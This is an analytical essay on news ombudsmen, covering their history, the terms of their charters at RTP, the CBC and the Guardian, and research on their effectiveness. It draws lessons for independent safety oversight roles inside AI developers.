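# What the record of news ombudsmen shows about internal oversight roles at AI labs

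## What a news ombudsman does, and the similar roles at AI developers

A newspaper or broadcaster pays a news ombudsman to investigate and judge complaints about its own journalism. Some organisations call the post public editor or readers' editor, but the work is much the same. An American newspaper first appointed an ombudsman in 1967, and a few dozen others followed over the next two decades. Most have since dropped the post, but public broadcasters in Canada, Europe and elsewhere still have ombudsmen.

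An ombudsman on the payroll can never be wholly independent because the employer creates, funds and maintains the post, as Alan Sunderland concedes in *The Role of a News Ombudsman* (2020). Sunderland oversaw complaints at Australia's public broadcaster before he ran the ombudsmen's international association. Companies that build advanced AI models face the same difficulty when they appoint people to check their safety work, and they have had much less time to learn from it.

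### One complaint, from story to verdict

On 20 September 2023 CBC, Canada's public broadcaster, published an online story headlined "Senate's top spender defends long list of contracts for outside consultants". The senator, Marilou McPhedran of Winnipeg, complained that the article might breach the CBC's code of journalistic standards, the Canadian news site Western Standard reported.

Complaints to the CBC go first to the people responsible for the story. The ombudsman's office records each one and can ask management for a reply, which is due within 20 business days. A complainant who is not satisfied with the reply may ask for a formal review. The ombudsman then checks the story against the CBC's published code, tells both sides the result and posts it on the ombudsman's own website.

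In McPhedran's case, the CBC quickly corrected most of the errors but kept the phrase "top spender". The two highest spenders in the Senate were caucus leaders. McPhedran had spent the most among senators without a leadership role, but the article didn't make that distinction. Maxime Bertrand, the ombudsman for the CBC's English services, agreed with McPhedran. The *2025-26 Annual Report* (Bertrand, 2026) explains that the CBC could not justify the headline by supplying the distinction afterwards, so the headline failed the standard for accuracy. This verdict came at least eighteen months after the story. According to Western Standard, the CBC's parliamentary bureau chief said that he regretted the errors and that a misleading tip from a Senate staff member had prompted the article.

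Bertrand could not have ordered any of this. Sunderland notes that ombudsmen usually recommend a correction or an apology, and that management decides whether to follow the advice. When managers refuse, some news organisations require them to explain why in public.

Few complaints get as far as McPhedran's. In the year to March 2026, Bertrand received 11,096 messages and sent 1,611 of them to programme makers for a direct response. Only 37 of those exchanges led to a request for formal review. Bertrand completed 23 reviews, finding for the CBC in 18, against it in four and partly against it in one. Another 56 requests from earlier years were still waiting. A count of verdicts would understate what the office does, because complaints also led the CBC to correct or improve 55 stories, whether or not there was a formal review.

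At a newspaper the work can be quicker and less formal. In *Press Ombudsmen* (1986), Sam Zagoria recalls a case from his time as ombudsman at The Washington Post. The paper had run a front-page story about a woman who smuggled cocaine into Miami in the body of a dead infant, and a Miami television reporter complained that he could find no support for it. Zagoria traced the anecdote from the Post's reporter to a colleague, who had heard it years earlier from a Customs agent. It was a hypothetical example from a training programme for agents, and the Post printed a correction.

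### Parliamentary ombudsmen and organisational ombuds

"Ombudsman" is Swedish for, roughly, "representative," and the role began in government. A parliamentary ombudsman investigates citizens' complaints about public agencies from outside them, so that an agency cannot dismiss its investigator. Sweden established the first in the early nineteenth century. The idea stayed in Scandinavia until the 1960s, when New Zealand, Canada and the United Kingdom adopted it, according to Nieman Lab's *From public to publics* (2021). Ombuds Blog (2026) reports that the international association for these public-sector offices now includes more than 200 of them in 100 countries.

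An organisational ombuds, by contrast, is a confidential, informal and neutral adviser to people inside an institution such as a university or a company. In Georgetown University's *Beyond the Headlines*, an ombuds for students there says the job does not include finding facts, making binding decisions, taking sides or keeping formal records. The ombuds may tell senior leaders about a pattern of problems, but does not disclose who came or what they said without permission. The Georgetown ombuds worries that students will mistake an ombudsman for an investigative arm of the institution, which is a fair description of a news ombudsman.

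If a company announces an "ombuds" and means the organisational kind, that person will never issue a public finding on a case, however well they do the work. The organisational kind is also more familiar in large institutions. The International Ombuds Association, a professional body for ombuds practitioners, has more than 1,100 members, whereas the association for news ombudsmen had about fifty in 2020.

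### Where the news ombudsman came from

Newspapers had tried internal checks long before they borrowed the Swedish word "ombudsman". In 1913 Ralph Pulitzer set up a Bureau of Accuracy and Fair Play at his New York World. *What do ombudsmen do?* (Tate, 1984) retells how the bureau's first director noticed that reports of shipwrecks kept including the rescue of the ship's cat. One wrecked ship had carried a cat, and editors scolded the reporters who left it out. From then on, those reporters put a cat in every shipwreck story. In 1922 the Japanese newspaper Asahi Shimbun set up a panel to deal with readers' complaints.

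The American post grew out of a later loss of trust. In 1947 the Hutchins Commission, a group of prominent non-journalists, warned newspapers to monitor themselves or expect the government to do it. Little happened for twenty years. *Addressing the "Error of our Ways" in Metajournalistic Discourse* (Roessner and Creech, 2025) describes separate proposals that two journalists made in 1967. Ben Bagdikian, a press critic writing in Esquire, hoped a brave owner would put a "community ombudsman" on the newspaper's board, perhaps without a vote, to speak for the public. A. H. Raskin, an editor on the editorial page of The New York Times, wanted newspapers to create "Departments of Internal Criticism". The head of each would be independent enough to act as ombudsman for the readers, "armed with authority to get something done about valid complaints".

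Norman Isaacs, who edited the Courier-Journal in Louisville, Kentucky, read Raskin's article and began looking for an ombudsman the next day. On 16 July 1967 the Courier-Journal and its sister paper, the Louisville Times, gave the title to John Herchenroeder, the assistant to the executive editor, who described the new role as an extension of what he had done for 25 years. Neither he nor his successors had written a column by the time Tate surveyed the field in 1984. Louisville's version was weaker than both proposals because its ombudsman worked for the head of the newsroom, had no position close to the owners, and had no public platform.

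The Washington Post went further in 1970 by appointing an ombudsman who answered complaints and also criticised the paper in a weekly column, the first in the country to do so. Ben Bradlee, the executive editor who made the appointment, thought the column essential: "It prevents editors from sweeping anything under the rug." Raskin's own newspaper declined to appoint an ombudsman at the time and instead opened a page for outside opinion in 1970.

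Publishers had mixed motives. Roessner and Creech analysed 204 articles, editorials and letters about the subject from 1960 to 1981. They conclude that the ombudsman gave newspapers a practical way to show accountability while the profession kept the authority to decide which criticisms were legitimate. Their conclusion is a fair warning about self-regulation in general, but it does not establish whether any particular ombudsman was powerless.

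### How many there have been

Estimates of the American peak differ because they count different things. Nieman Lab gives about 35, apparently for American members of the Organization of News Ombudsmen (ONO), the international association. Sunderland gives more than forty newspapers that employed an ombudsman, but one person often served two papers under the same owner. Roessner and Creech give "more than three dozen" news organisations that opened an ombudsman's desk in the decade or so after 1967, though some of those desks soon closed. Figures for other countries are less complete. Poynter (2017), for instance, cites a University of Buenos Aires count for Latin America.

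| Date | Number | What the number counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1984 | 29 | Ombudsmen at US newspapers, serving 36 papers | Tate |
| January 1986 | 42 | Entries on ONO's list for the US and Canada, five of them Canadian | Zagoria |
| Early 2010 | At least 30 | Ombudsmen at Latin American media | Poynter |
| August 2020 | About 50 | ONO members worldwide, including standards editors | Sunderland |
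| March 2021 | 6 | American members of ONO | Nieman Lab |

The 1986 list includes 37 American entries, two of them vice-presidents at the television networks CBS and ABC. A reasonable estimate of the peak is therefore 35 to 40 people. The country had well over a thousand daily newspapers at the time, so even then few of them had an ombudsman. Numbers fell when newspaper revenue did, and four of the six American ombudsmen left in 2021 worked in public media. National Public Radio (NPR) still has a public editor, whom the University of Maryland's journalism college will host from January 2027, according to Editor & Publisher's *NPR and University of Maryland partner to host public editor*.

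ONO's membership is a poor guide to the number of ombudsmen because it includes standards editors. *A word from the board* (Smit, Nagler and colleagues, 2023) reported at the end of 2023 that membership was still rising. The same newsletter announced a new name, the Organization of News Ombuds and Standards Editors, and welcomed the standards editor of The New York Times. A standards editor mostly writes guidelines, trains journalists and advises them before publication. This work is useful, but it need not involve any public finding against the employer.

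### Oversight roles at AI developers

AI developers have set up several kinds of oversight role. Some have had advisory boards, usually made up of outsiders who don't run the company. Others give the task to a committee of the board of directors, as OpenAI did with its Safety and Security Committee, or to a senior employee, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. Such an officer typically oversees the company's safety framework, a published policy on which dangers the company tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. There are also channels for staff to report concerns, and a company may have an internal audit team, which checks risk management and reports to the directors instead of to management. The closest match to a news ombudsman would be a safety ombudsperson, a proposed post inside an AI developer whose holder would investigate safety concerns and report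 on them independently of management.

The two fields are comparable because in both the company pays its own critic. A publisher or an AI developer can choose somebody agreeable, keep the findings private or let the contract lapse after a bad report. Newspapers have employed such critics for almost sixty years and have often printed their findings, so outsiders can study how the arrangement has worked. The comparison is weaker on access to evidence. McPhedran and any reader could check the headline against published Senate expenses, but outsiders usually cannot examine an unreleased model or the results of a company's internal tests. An AI developer's critic may be the only person able to tell the public what went wrong, so the terms of the post matter more than they do at a newspaper.

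### Tenure, reporting line and publication right

Tenure covers how long the post-holder serves, who can remove them and on what grounds. The strongest form allows removal only for cause, meaning a stated reason such as misconduct, and not for unwelcome findings. The CBC's ombudsman serves five years, and the CBC can end the contract early only for gross misconduct or conduct that breaches its code. By the mid-1980s The Washington Post used a two-year contract that it could not renew. Zagoria thought this helped because an ombudsman who cannot be reappointed has less reason to go easy on management.

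The reporting line runs to the person or body that the post-holder answers to and gives findings to. Sunderland insists that this person should not be the editor-in-chief or the head of news, whose work the ombudsman judges. Bertrand reports to the president of the CBC and, through the president, to the board of directors.

A publication right is the power to make findings public without the employer's approval or editing. Of the 29 American ombudsmen in Tate's count, 21 wrote regular columns, and the other eight relied on memos, newsletters and telephone calls. Management can ignore a memo without readers knowing. A regular column is not a publication right either if an editor can hold it back.

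These terms depend on one another, and one can test them together by asking whether the post-holder can publish an unwelcome finding and keep the job. If not, the post is closer to public relations, whatever its title.

The St. Petersburg Times in Florida failed this test in 1980. Dorothy Smiljanich, its acting ombudsman, wrote a column questioning why the paper had sent three black journalists, and no white ones, to cover race riots in Miami. The journalists felt she had impugned their integrity. The executive editor, Robert Haiman, sided with them and told her to apologise publicly or quit. She quit, and he scrapped the post. Even if her column was unfair, the problem was that she could publish criticism of the newsroom but its editor then decided what happened to her.

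Art Nauman of The Sacramento Bee fared better. In the spring of 1985 he wrote a long column about his paper's practice of asking public figures to endorse it in advertisements. He noted that the Bee had just run a cartoon attacking the politician Geraldine Ferraro for endorsing a soft drink, and suggested that someone mean-spirited might call this corporate hypocrisy. He was still listed as the Bee's ombudsman in ONO's January 1986 list.

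The test works only where somebody has published such a finding. An ombudsman who never criticises the employer may have little to criticise, or may be worried about getting another contract, and a reader cannot tell which from the columns alone. In that case the best evidence is the written terms of the post.

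## What ombudsmen's charters and contracts guaranteed

An ombudsman's terms may be set out in a law, a published mandate or a private contract. Portugal's parliament passed a law providing for two ombudsmen at the public broadcaster, RTP. The CBC and the Guardian, a London newspaper, have published their own rules for the role. American newspapers mostly used contracts that readers never saw, so outsiders depend on what former ombudsmen remember of them.

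### The usual contract

Jeffrey Dvorkin was NPR's first ombudsman, from 2000 to 2006, and later ran ONO, which publishes his handbook for new ombudsmen, *The Modern News Ombudsman* (Dvorkin, 2020). The handbook describes a typical contract of two or three years, renewable if both sides agree. The ombudsman chooses which complaints to investigate, answers to the publisher or president and the board, and usually has a weekly column. Often, the employer can dismiss the ombudsman during the term only for "cause". Dvorkin warns that the legal meaning of "cause" varies from place to place and may include dishonesty, absenteeism or breach of trust. An angry publisher could try to call a damaging column a "breach of trust", so a careful contract would define that phrase.

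Dvorkin also mentions a "no fire-no re-hire" clause, under which the employer can neither dismiss the ombudsman during the term nor offer them another job afterwards. This leaves management with little means of punishing or rewarding the ombudsman. Other news organisations appoint one of their own journalists for a few years and then take that person back as a reporter or manager. Dvorkin thinks each arrangement has advantages and disadvantages. That seems too lenient towards the second, since a journalist who expects to return to the newsroom is judging people who may soon be colleagues or bosses.

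He argues much more firmly that an ombudsman should have no managerial authority. An ombudsman who could hire or fire people or change a story would look like another manager, and neither the staff nor the public would trust the verdicts.

### The terms side by side

RTP's terms are in *Lei n.º 8/2007* (2007), the law that contains the company's statutes. Joaquim Fidalgo surveyed journalists at three Portuguese daily newspapers that had ombudsmen, including Público, where he had held the post. *The ombudsman's role in the eyes of the newsroom* (Fidalgo, 2002) quotes from the statutes that such newspapers published. The Guardian's *Readers' editor terms of reference* (2009) cover the column, corrections and removal, and the paper's owner, the Scott Trust (2024), has since added the appointment to its governance framework. The evidence for the American posts is weaker, and most of it comes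 from interviews that the journalism institute Poynter (2021) published with eight former ombudsmen. A dash in the table means the source does not give the term.

| Post | Who appoints | Term | Removal | Reports to | Publication | Getting answers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTP, two ombudsmen | RTP's board, if an outside council agrees | Two years, renewable once | No dismissal during the term | Independent of RTP's management; annual report goes to the media regulator | Weekly programme | Staff must hand over documents and reply to findings | *Lei n.º 8/2007* |
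| CBC | President, after a committee's recommendation | Five years, plus up to five more | Only for gross misconduct or a breach of the code of conduct | President and, through the president, the board | Own website | May step in if the CBC does not reply to a complaint | Bertrand |
| The Guardian | Scott Trust, on the editor-in-chief's advice | Three years (two in 2009) | In the first two years, only by a vote of the Trust (2009) | Scott Trust | Regular column without prior approval | Editor must see that staff cooperate | The Guardian; the Scott Trust |
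| Portuguese dailies | Editor and publisher | Two or three years | No removal during the term | Independent of other company bodies | Criticism in the paper's own pages | — | Fidalgo |
| The Washington Post | Executive editor (1970) | Two years, not renewable (mid-1980s) | Contract named nobody with the power to dismiss (2009) | Nobody | Column | Backing of top management | Zagoria; Poynter |
| The New York Times | — | — | Only for doing no work or breaking written ethics rules | Publisher | Column and blog | By custom | Poynter |
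| NPR | — | — | — | President or chief executive | Weekly online column | Staff had to reply "in a timely manner" | Dvorkin; Poynter |
| The Boston Globe | — | — | — | — | Column, which the publisher could block | — | Poynter |
| Stars and Stripes | — | — | — | Nobody at the newspaper | — | — | Poynter |

Clark Hoyt, public editor of The New York Times from 2007 to 2010, recalled the narrow grounds for dismissal listed in the table. Andrew Alexander, who became The Washington Post's ombudsman in 2009, had a one-page contract. His wife, a lawyer, asked who could fire him, and neither of them could work it out. Alexander cites this as proof of his independence and says the Post never interfered. But since the contract didn't say who could fire him, it also didn't bar anyone from doing so.

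Richard Chacón had a weaker formal position at The Boston Globe in 2005 and 2006. The publisher, Richard Gilman, could read his drafts and stop a column. Chacón wrote one criticising Gilman for not disclosing that he and the Globe's owner had a stake in the Boston Red Sox baseball team. Gilman saw it before publication and disliked it, but let it run.

Margaret Sullivan, public editor of The New York Times from 2012 to 2016, could get answers without any formal power to demand them. If an editor had refused to talk to her, she could have printed the refusal, which she says would have been scandalous in that newsroom. Control over a column can therefore partly substitute for a right to answers, at least where editors would be embarrassed by refusing to answer.

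### RTP: a post set up by law

RTP has one ombudsman for radio listeners and another for television viewers. Its board nominates people of recognised professional merit, credibility and integrity who have worked in communication during the previous five years. The nomination then goes to the Opinion Council, an advisory body with members from trade unions, employers' associations, religious communities, parents' groups and viewers' groups, among others. The council's opinion is binding, so the board cannot appoint a candidate whom the council has properly rejected.

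The council can veto a nominee only for failing to meet the legal requirements, and it cannot propose its own candidate. If it does not respond within 30 days, the law treats its opinion as favourable.

Under RTP's *Dos Provedores do Ouvinte e do Telespetador*, which the council approved in September 2021, members interview the nominees and vote in secret. The council must give reasons for rejecting a nominee, but its members do not have to explain their votes, so it agreed in advance on the qualities to look for. These include independence from people inside and outside RTP, and the ability to handle divisive subjects such as bullfighting and racism.

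An RTP ombudsman serves two years, and only death, permanent incapacity or resignation can end the term early. This is stronger protection than a rule allowing removal for cause, since RTP cannot use even a misconduct charge to get rid of a critic. It also means that RTP may have to keep a bad ombudsman for up to two years.

The weak point is the second term, because renewal follows the same procedure as the first appointment and the board has to nominate the ombudsman again. If the board drops a good ombudsman, the council cannot reverse that decision, although it can block a poor candidate. The board also sets the ombudsmen's pay. Some ombudsmen have continued in practice. The listeners' ombudsman began a second term with the council's approval, according to RTP's *Provedora do Ouvinte Relatorio de Atividade 2024* (2025), and a viewers' ombudsman at RTP has written of four years in the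 post.

The law gives the ombudsmen unusually strong rights of access. Managers and staff must promptly hand over the information and documents that an ombudsman requests, and must open RTP's premises and records, subject to professional secrecy. The ombudsman must hear the people under criticism before reaching an opinion, and must also make those people's views public. They then have five days, or whatever deadline the ombudsman sets, to send a reasoned reply and take "the necessary measures". The articles on the ombudsmen do not specify who decides which measures are necessary, and they contain no penalty for doing nothing.

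The 2007 law gave each ombudsman a weekly programme of at least fifteen minutes at a suitable hour, so RTP could not drop it or air it in the middle of the night. By 2024 the programme was also limited to one hour a month, enough for only four fifteen-minute episodes. The council's 2021 rules also require the ombudsmen to agree the details of broadcasting with the channel directors, whose work they may be criticising. The arrangement has lasted despite these constraints, and the viewers' ombudsman, Clara Almeida Santos, was still presenting RTP's *Ouvir Quem Vê* (2026) in September 2026.

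### The CBC: an appointment committee and a job ban

Under the CBC's mandate, which Bertrand reprints, the president sets up a selection committee of four. One member is a CBC manager, one is a working CBC journalist, and two represent the public and cannot have worked for the CBC in the previous three years. The manager and the journalist choose one of the public members as chair.

Management therefore has only one vote in four on the recommendation. But the president chooses when to consult and whom to put on the committee, and the mandate has no procedure for a president who dislikes the committee's choice.

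The CBC's limits on dismissal leave open who decides whether a breach of its code has occurred. If management decides, the protection is weaker than it looks. *CBC/Radio-Canada*, a background paper on the broadcaster, reports that Canada's broadcasting regulator asked for a review of the nomination criteria and the grounds for termination, to ensure the ombudsman's independence.

After leaving, an ombudsman cannot take any other CBC job for two years, although the next ombudsman may hire them to help in the office. The ban makes it harder for managers to hint at a comfortable job in return for lenient findings. It does not address the term extension of up to five years, which is a larger reward, and the mandate does not specify who grants it.

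The CBC ombudsman has fairly secure control over publishing individual reviews, because the office posts them itself. The annual report goes to the president and the board, and the CBC may publish a summary instead of the full text. The report must include any action management took on the findings, unless the law or a labour agreement forbids disclosure.

The mandate is more restrictive about investigations that go beyond a single complaint, and the ombudsman needs management's agreement for a wider study of how the CBC has covered a subject. The ombudsman can get around this by choosing an independent panel to assess coverage over a period. Bertrand's office used one for the 2025 federal election, when 16 people followed the CBC's output for 29 days. In February 2026, the panel's three chairs presented their criticisms directly to the CBC's senior news managers, which had not happened before.

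### The Guardian: a free column and an owner above the editor

Under the Guardian's 2009 terms, the readers' editor is to write a regular column, weekly if possible. Neither the paper's editor nor other staff can require prior approval, except on "matters of fact, style, spelling and grammar", so the paper's editor cannot stop a column for being unfair or embarrassing. The exception for facts is sensible, but people often dispute the facts in serious cases, and there is no rule for settling such disputes.

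The readers' editor can require the editor to make sure that staff cooperate, including those in the commercial departments when a complaint concerns them. The readers' editor also has the right to attend news conferences and budget meetings. But because the editor is responsible for securing cooperation, this power is least useful when the complaint is about the editor's own decision.

The readers' editor decides on corrections and apologies after consulting the editor or managing editor. This is more power than most ombudsmen have. It does not cover corrections that might damage the paper's defence in an actual or possible lawsuit, corrections that are the subject of a complaint to the press regulator of the time, or cases where the journalist concerned might take legal action. These exceptions could prevent the readers' editor from ruling on some of the paper's worst mistakes. The 2009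 terms partly make up for this by letting the readers' editor refer serious grievances to an external ombudsman.

Only a vote of the Scott Trust could remove the readers' editor during the first two years, after which the protection lapsed. The clause prevented the editor from dismissing the readers' editor, but it did not require cause for removal, because the Trust did not have to give a reason.

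The term has changed more than once since then. Paul Chadwick had no term limit when he took the post in 2016, according to iMediaEthics' *Guardian Gets 'Global Readers Editor' Paul Chadwick*. The Trust's 2024 framework sets a three-year term. Shortly before Elisabeth Ribbans succeeded Chadwick, Press Gazette wrote that she would report directly to the Trust and could order corrections where necessary.

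Sending findings to the Trust is useful because the Trust can remove the editor-in-chief. But it appoints the readers' editor on the editor-in-chief's advice, and the editor-in-chief sits on its board. The directors do meet without the editor-in-chief at least once a year, and a committee of the Trust receives the readers' editor's annual report. That committee has no say in editorial decisions, so if it hears about a pattern of errors, it cannot tell the newsroom to change its coverage.

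At RTP, the CBC and the Guardian, an ombudsman who wants to stay on depends on the employer or its owner. The Washington Post's old non-renewable contract was much cruder than these charters, but it dealt with this dependence better.

### Insiders, outsiders and the "ethics cop"

A good charter or contract may not help much if the ombudsman cannot see what is wrong. Christopher Meyers argued in 2000 that ombudsmen tend to be veteran journalists who are too attached to the profession's values to break with them. He preferred someone who had left journalism fairly young for another career, for instance at a university, and who would understand a newsroom without sharing all its habits. Meyers also wanted ombudsmen to have real power to intervene in the work of the newspaper and its journalists. Otherwise, he thought, the press would not police itself credibly enough to win back public trust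 and avoid outside regulation.

Theodore Glasser, another critic whom Fidalgo quotes, complained that ombudsmen readily scolded individuals for errors of judgement but seldom questioned the standards behind those errors.

Fidalgo accepts that this is a dilemma, but replies that journalists listen to a critic who has done their job, and that a complete outsider would struggle to win the same authority. He suggests that some closeness to the profession may be "a fair price to pay" for being effective, and adds that other critics of the press can question its deeper assumptions. He objects more strongly to the extra powers. He argues that an ombudsman who acted as an "ethics cop" would get in the way of the editors who run the paper, and that journalists would become defensive and stop cooperating.

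Employers have largely agreed with Fidalgo about whom to appoint. The European Journalism Observatory's *The Mediators* (2007) reports that the average ombudsman in central and northern Europe was 67 and had decades of experience in journalism. The CBC's committee, which had two public members, also recommended an insider in 2024. According to CBC/Radio-Canada's *Maxime Bertrand appointed new CBC Ombudsman* (2024), Bertrand had been a journalist at the broadcaster for more than 30 years and was then answering audience complaints for its French-language service. She has since found against the CBC several times, so a long career inside does not prevent unwelcome verdicts. But her findings on accuracy apply the CBC's own code, and Glasser expected that sort of criticism from insiders.

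Experience does not guarantee a welcome either. Dvorkin had been NPR's head of news before he became its ombudsman, but managers met him with "stony silence" at the daily editorial meetings, and he stopped going after a few weeks. At The Boston Globe, some colleagues treated Chacón like an internal affairs officer investigating other police, although his main tools were a column and a summary of readers' comments.

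Fidalgo's worry about the "ethics cop" is convincing if the ombudsman can overrule an editor or discipline a reporter, but much less convincing if the ombudsman only has a right to see documents and get answers. RTP's ombudsmen have that right and still cannot change a programme. Meyers's case for appointing a former journalist with some distance from the trade does not depend on his case for stronger powers, so an employer could accept either proposal alone.

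### Whether employers kept their promises

A charter shows what an employer promised, but not whether the employer kept the promise. In the European Journalism Observatory's survey of 50 ombudsmen, none of those in English-speaking countries saw any problem with criticising their own newspaper. But 16 per cent in central and northern Europe, and 18 per cent in a group made up of France, Spain, Portugal and Latin American countries, indicated that they were not in a position to do so. These ombudsmen could not do a central part of their job, whatever their terms promised, though with so few respondents each percentage represents only a handful of people.

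An ombudsman's length of service is weak evidence of whether the newspaper respected the role's independence. The Brazilian newspaper Folha de S.Paulo created its post in 1989, and Suzana Singer held it from April 2010 to April 2014 (Palau-Sampio, Gutiérrez-Lozano and Gómez-Mompart, *Ombudsman and active readers. Interaction and journalistic quality*, 2016). Her four years in office could mean that the newspaper respected her independence, or that she never seriously tested it.

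Interference can also be too mild to breach a contract. Dvorkin answered only to NPR's president and board, but managers sometimes asked if he could write something that showed NPR in a better light. He held meetings with them to explain his job. A less confident ombudsman might have done what they suggested, and no one would have breached the contract.

A guarantee can fail by accident. From 6 August to 6 October 2025, a fault in the complaint form on the CBC ombudsman's web page stopped messages from arriving, although the people who sent them had a right to complain and to ask for a review. The fault came to light only because Bertrand's counterpart at the French-language service discovered that some complainants had not received replies.

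## What surveys and studies of columns found

A good contract lets an ombudsman criticise the employer, but it does not show whether the ombudsman did so or whether anything changed afterwards. To find out, researchers have mostly surveyed ombudsmen and the journalists they work with. A few have compared newspapers with and without an ombudsman, or read large numbers of columns.

### How ombudsmen see the job

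In the 1980s James Ettema and Theodore Glasser surveyed American ombudsmen to find out whether they were press critics or public relations practitioners. Their study, *Public Accountability or Public Relations?* (1987), found "an ambiguous answer" in the ombudsmen's own attitudes. According to Fidalgo, the ombudsmen rated some typical public relations activities as very important to their work, but did not recognise them as public relations when asked directly.

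The ratings are probably better evidence than the direct answers. Ombudsmen who see themselves as independent critics are unlikely to say they work in public relations, but they have less reason to play down how much they value calming an angry caller. In *The Ombudsman Puzzle* (Dorroh, 2005), Mike Needs, the public editor of the Akron Beacon Journal in Ohio, says he feels successful when a call that began in anger ends in a reasonable conversation. A customer service department would be pleased with that too, but such a call can still be honest work, because the ombudsman may also have learned about a real mistake.

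Employers wanted contradictory things as well. Ettema and Glasser argued that editors reject a strong ombudsman who would speak for readers, because they expect newsroom morale to suffer. Editors also reject a weak one who would speak for the newspaper, because that would be "mere public relations".

A 1985 census of North American newspaper ombudsmen, published by the Silha Center, a media ethics institute at the University of Minnesota, produced similarly muddled results. Zagoria reports that most of the ombudsmen thought they should be neutral between the newspaper and its readers, and that the same number agreed that an ombudsman's loyalty is, "in the final analysis", to the readers. Since a majority accepted each statement, some must have accepted both. Holding both views is defensible if an ombudsman judges each complaint neutrally but does the job for the readers' benefit, but harder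 to defend if neutrality means giving the employer the benefit of the doubt.

*Readers' Advocates or Newspapers' Ambassadors?* (van Dalen and Deuze, 2006) combined a questionnaire with open-ended interviews and found that Dutch ombudsmen saw themselves partly as the readers' advocate and partly as the paper's ambassador, who defends its interests. *De Nieuwsombudsman* (Evers, Groenhart and van Groesen, 2009) counted 12 Dutch news organisations where somebody did at least part of the job. Some posts left little room for advocacy: two readers' editors said they were expressly not supposed to criticise the content of their newspapers. In such a small field, a couple of such posts can noticeably change a survey's results.

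*The End of Ombudsmen?* (Ferrucci, 2019) examined the role after most of the American newspapers that once had an ombudsman had dropped the post. According to Roessner and Creech's summary, newspapers had hired ombudsmen for different reasons and the work varied, but the posts seemed to share some purposes: acting as a watchdog, representing the public, dealing with management and looking after the newspaper's reputation. Ombudsmen cannot easily act as watchdogs and look after the paper's reputation when their findings would embarrass it.

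Former ombudsmen have described drifting from one of these purposes to another. Clark Hoyt told Poynter that he worked for the public at The New York Times but often ended up explaining the newspaper's values to the public. Kenneth Starck, an academic and former ombudsman of an Iowa newspaper, told The Christian Science Monitor that the function of some of his colleagues was "more public relations" than representing the public.

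None of these surveys can establish how independent an ombudsman is, because people describe their own motives generously and may not notice their own caution. Questions about the limits of the job are more useful. The European Journalism Observatory asked whether ombudsmen could criticise their own newspaper. It also found that about 80 per cent of ombudsmen in English-speaking countries worked full time, while in other regions the share was as low as 30 per cent. More than a fifth of those in central and northern Europe wrote no column, so their readers had little chance of seeing whether they ever criticised the newspaper.

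### What journalists said about their ombudsmen

Journalists can judge better than ombudsmen whether the ombudsman affects their work. In June and July 2001, Fidalgo sent a questionnaire to all 457 full-time journalists at Público, Diário de Notícias and Jornal de Notícias, the three Portuguese dailies that had ombudsmen at the time. He received 250 usable replies (55 per cent).

Of those who replied, 98 per cent approved of having an ombudsman at their own newspaper, and 94 per cent wanted one at every Portuguese paper. Three-quarters read the ombudsman's weekly column always or almost always, and 60 per cent usually or often agreed with the verdicts. Fifty-nine per cent called their ombudsman's work effective, 6 per cent called it very effective, and about a third thought it had little or no effect.

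Fidalgo also asked what this effectiveness consisted of, and let people choose up to three answers from a list.

| What the ombudsman's effectiveness consisted of | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| More openness towards readers | 77% |
| More attention by journalists in their daily routines | 67% |
| More internal debate about problems in making the newspaper | 48% |
| A better image for the newspaper or company | 31% |
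| Concrete changes in the newspaper | 7% |

These figures add up to 230 per cent, so they are shares of respondents, not of answers. Fidalgo does not say whether he asked everyone or only those who had called the work effective. He probably asked only those who had called it effective, because he asked a matching question about the reasons for failure only of people who saw little or no effect. The 7 per cent would then be about 11 journalists, or about 18 if everyone answered. Others may have noticed a concrete change but left it out of their top three.

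Of the people who thought the ombudsman ineffective, just over half said that the ombudsman had no real power to make changes, 47 per cent blamed the strength of newsroom routines, and 39 per cent said that executives ignored the recommendations. The most common explanation is a difficulty for Fidalgo, who opposes giving ombudsmen power over the newsroom. An employer could more easily address the complaint about executives, by requiring them to answer each recommendation in public.

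The journalists who replied may have been friendlier to the ombudsman than the newsrooms as a whole. Fidalgo had been Público's ombudsman for two years, and a journalist who disliked ombudsmen may not have bothered to fill in his questionnaire. People in leading positions were 16 per cent of those he wrote to but 23 per cent of those who answered, and they tended to read the column and agree with it more than others did. Among journalists aged 46 to 55, 80 per cent usually or often agreed with the ombudsman, compared with 55 per cent of those aged 25 or under. The 98 per cent approval is therefore less impressive, and it is more significant that only 7 per cent of even a sympathetic group mentioned a concrete change.

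An American study found more muted opinions at The Sacramento Bee. Bradford Bollinger, a master's student at California State University at Chico, asked colleagues of Art Nauman, one of the country's most respected ombudsmen, what they thought of him. Tate reports that they considered him credible but were neutral on whether he made the paper more accurate, fair and accountable. Bollinger also asked ombudsmen around the country whether they had any demonstrable effect on their newspapers. Nauman compared the question to asking how much a priest prevents sinning, and the ombudsmen said they didn't know.

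Journalists' opinions of the ombudsman also differ between newspapers. Fidalgo reports that a 1989 study by Simon Langlois and Florian Sauvageau found opposite opinions among journalists at two Canadian dailies about how useful the ombudsman was to their work. An average across newspapers can therefore hide the difference between one where the arrangement works and one where the staff don't find it useful.

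Support in the newsroom does not protect the post either. Tate notes that a 1974 study at the St. Petersburg Times found considerable support for the ombudsman among the staff, but the editor abolished the post six years later.

### Newspapers with and without an ombudsman

David Pritchard came closer to a direct test in 1993 by comparing journalists at newspapers with and without an ombudsman. He asked them, among other things, whether controversial methods of gathering news could be justified. According to Fidalgo, Pritchard found no substantial difference between the groups on such questions, though younger journalists were more likely to accept the disputed methods. Journalists who worked with an ombudsman did have a higher opinion of their own newspaper's performance.

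This is evidence against the idea that ombudsmen change what journalists believe. It is weaker evidence about what journalists do, because a reporter who sees nothing wrong with a trick may still avoid it for fear of appearing in the ombudsman's column. Pritchard cited earlier research suggesting that journalists took more care when their paper had an ombudsman. He said this might be because they feared public criticism or a black mark in their personnel file, or because the newspaper already had a culture of careful work.

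The second explanation raises a selection problem, which affects every comparison of this kind. Newspapers choose whether to have an ombudsman, and those that want one may already differ from the rest. Suppose a careful newspaper makes two serious errors a week and a careless one makes six. If the careful paper appoints an ombudsman and still makes two, a researcher comparing the papers will find that the one with an ombudsman makes a third as many errors, even though the ombudsman hasn't prevented any.

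Tate observes that newspapers with ombudsmen tend to be fairly responsible already, so nobody sees a dramatic improvement when the ombudsman starts work. Fidalgo goes further and sees ombudsmen as more a result of high standards than a cause of them. He thinks they strengthen an ethical concern the newsroom already has. If he is right, the newsrooms that would benefit most from an ombudsman are the least likely to have one.

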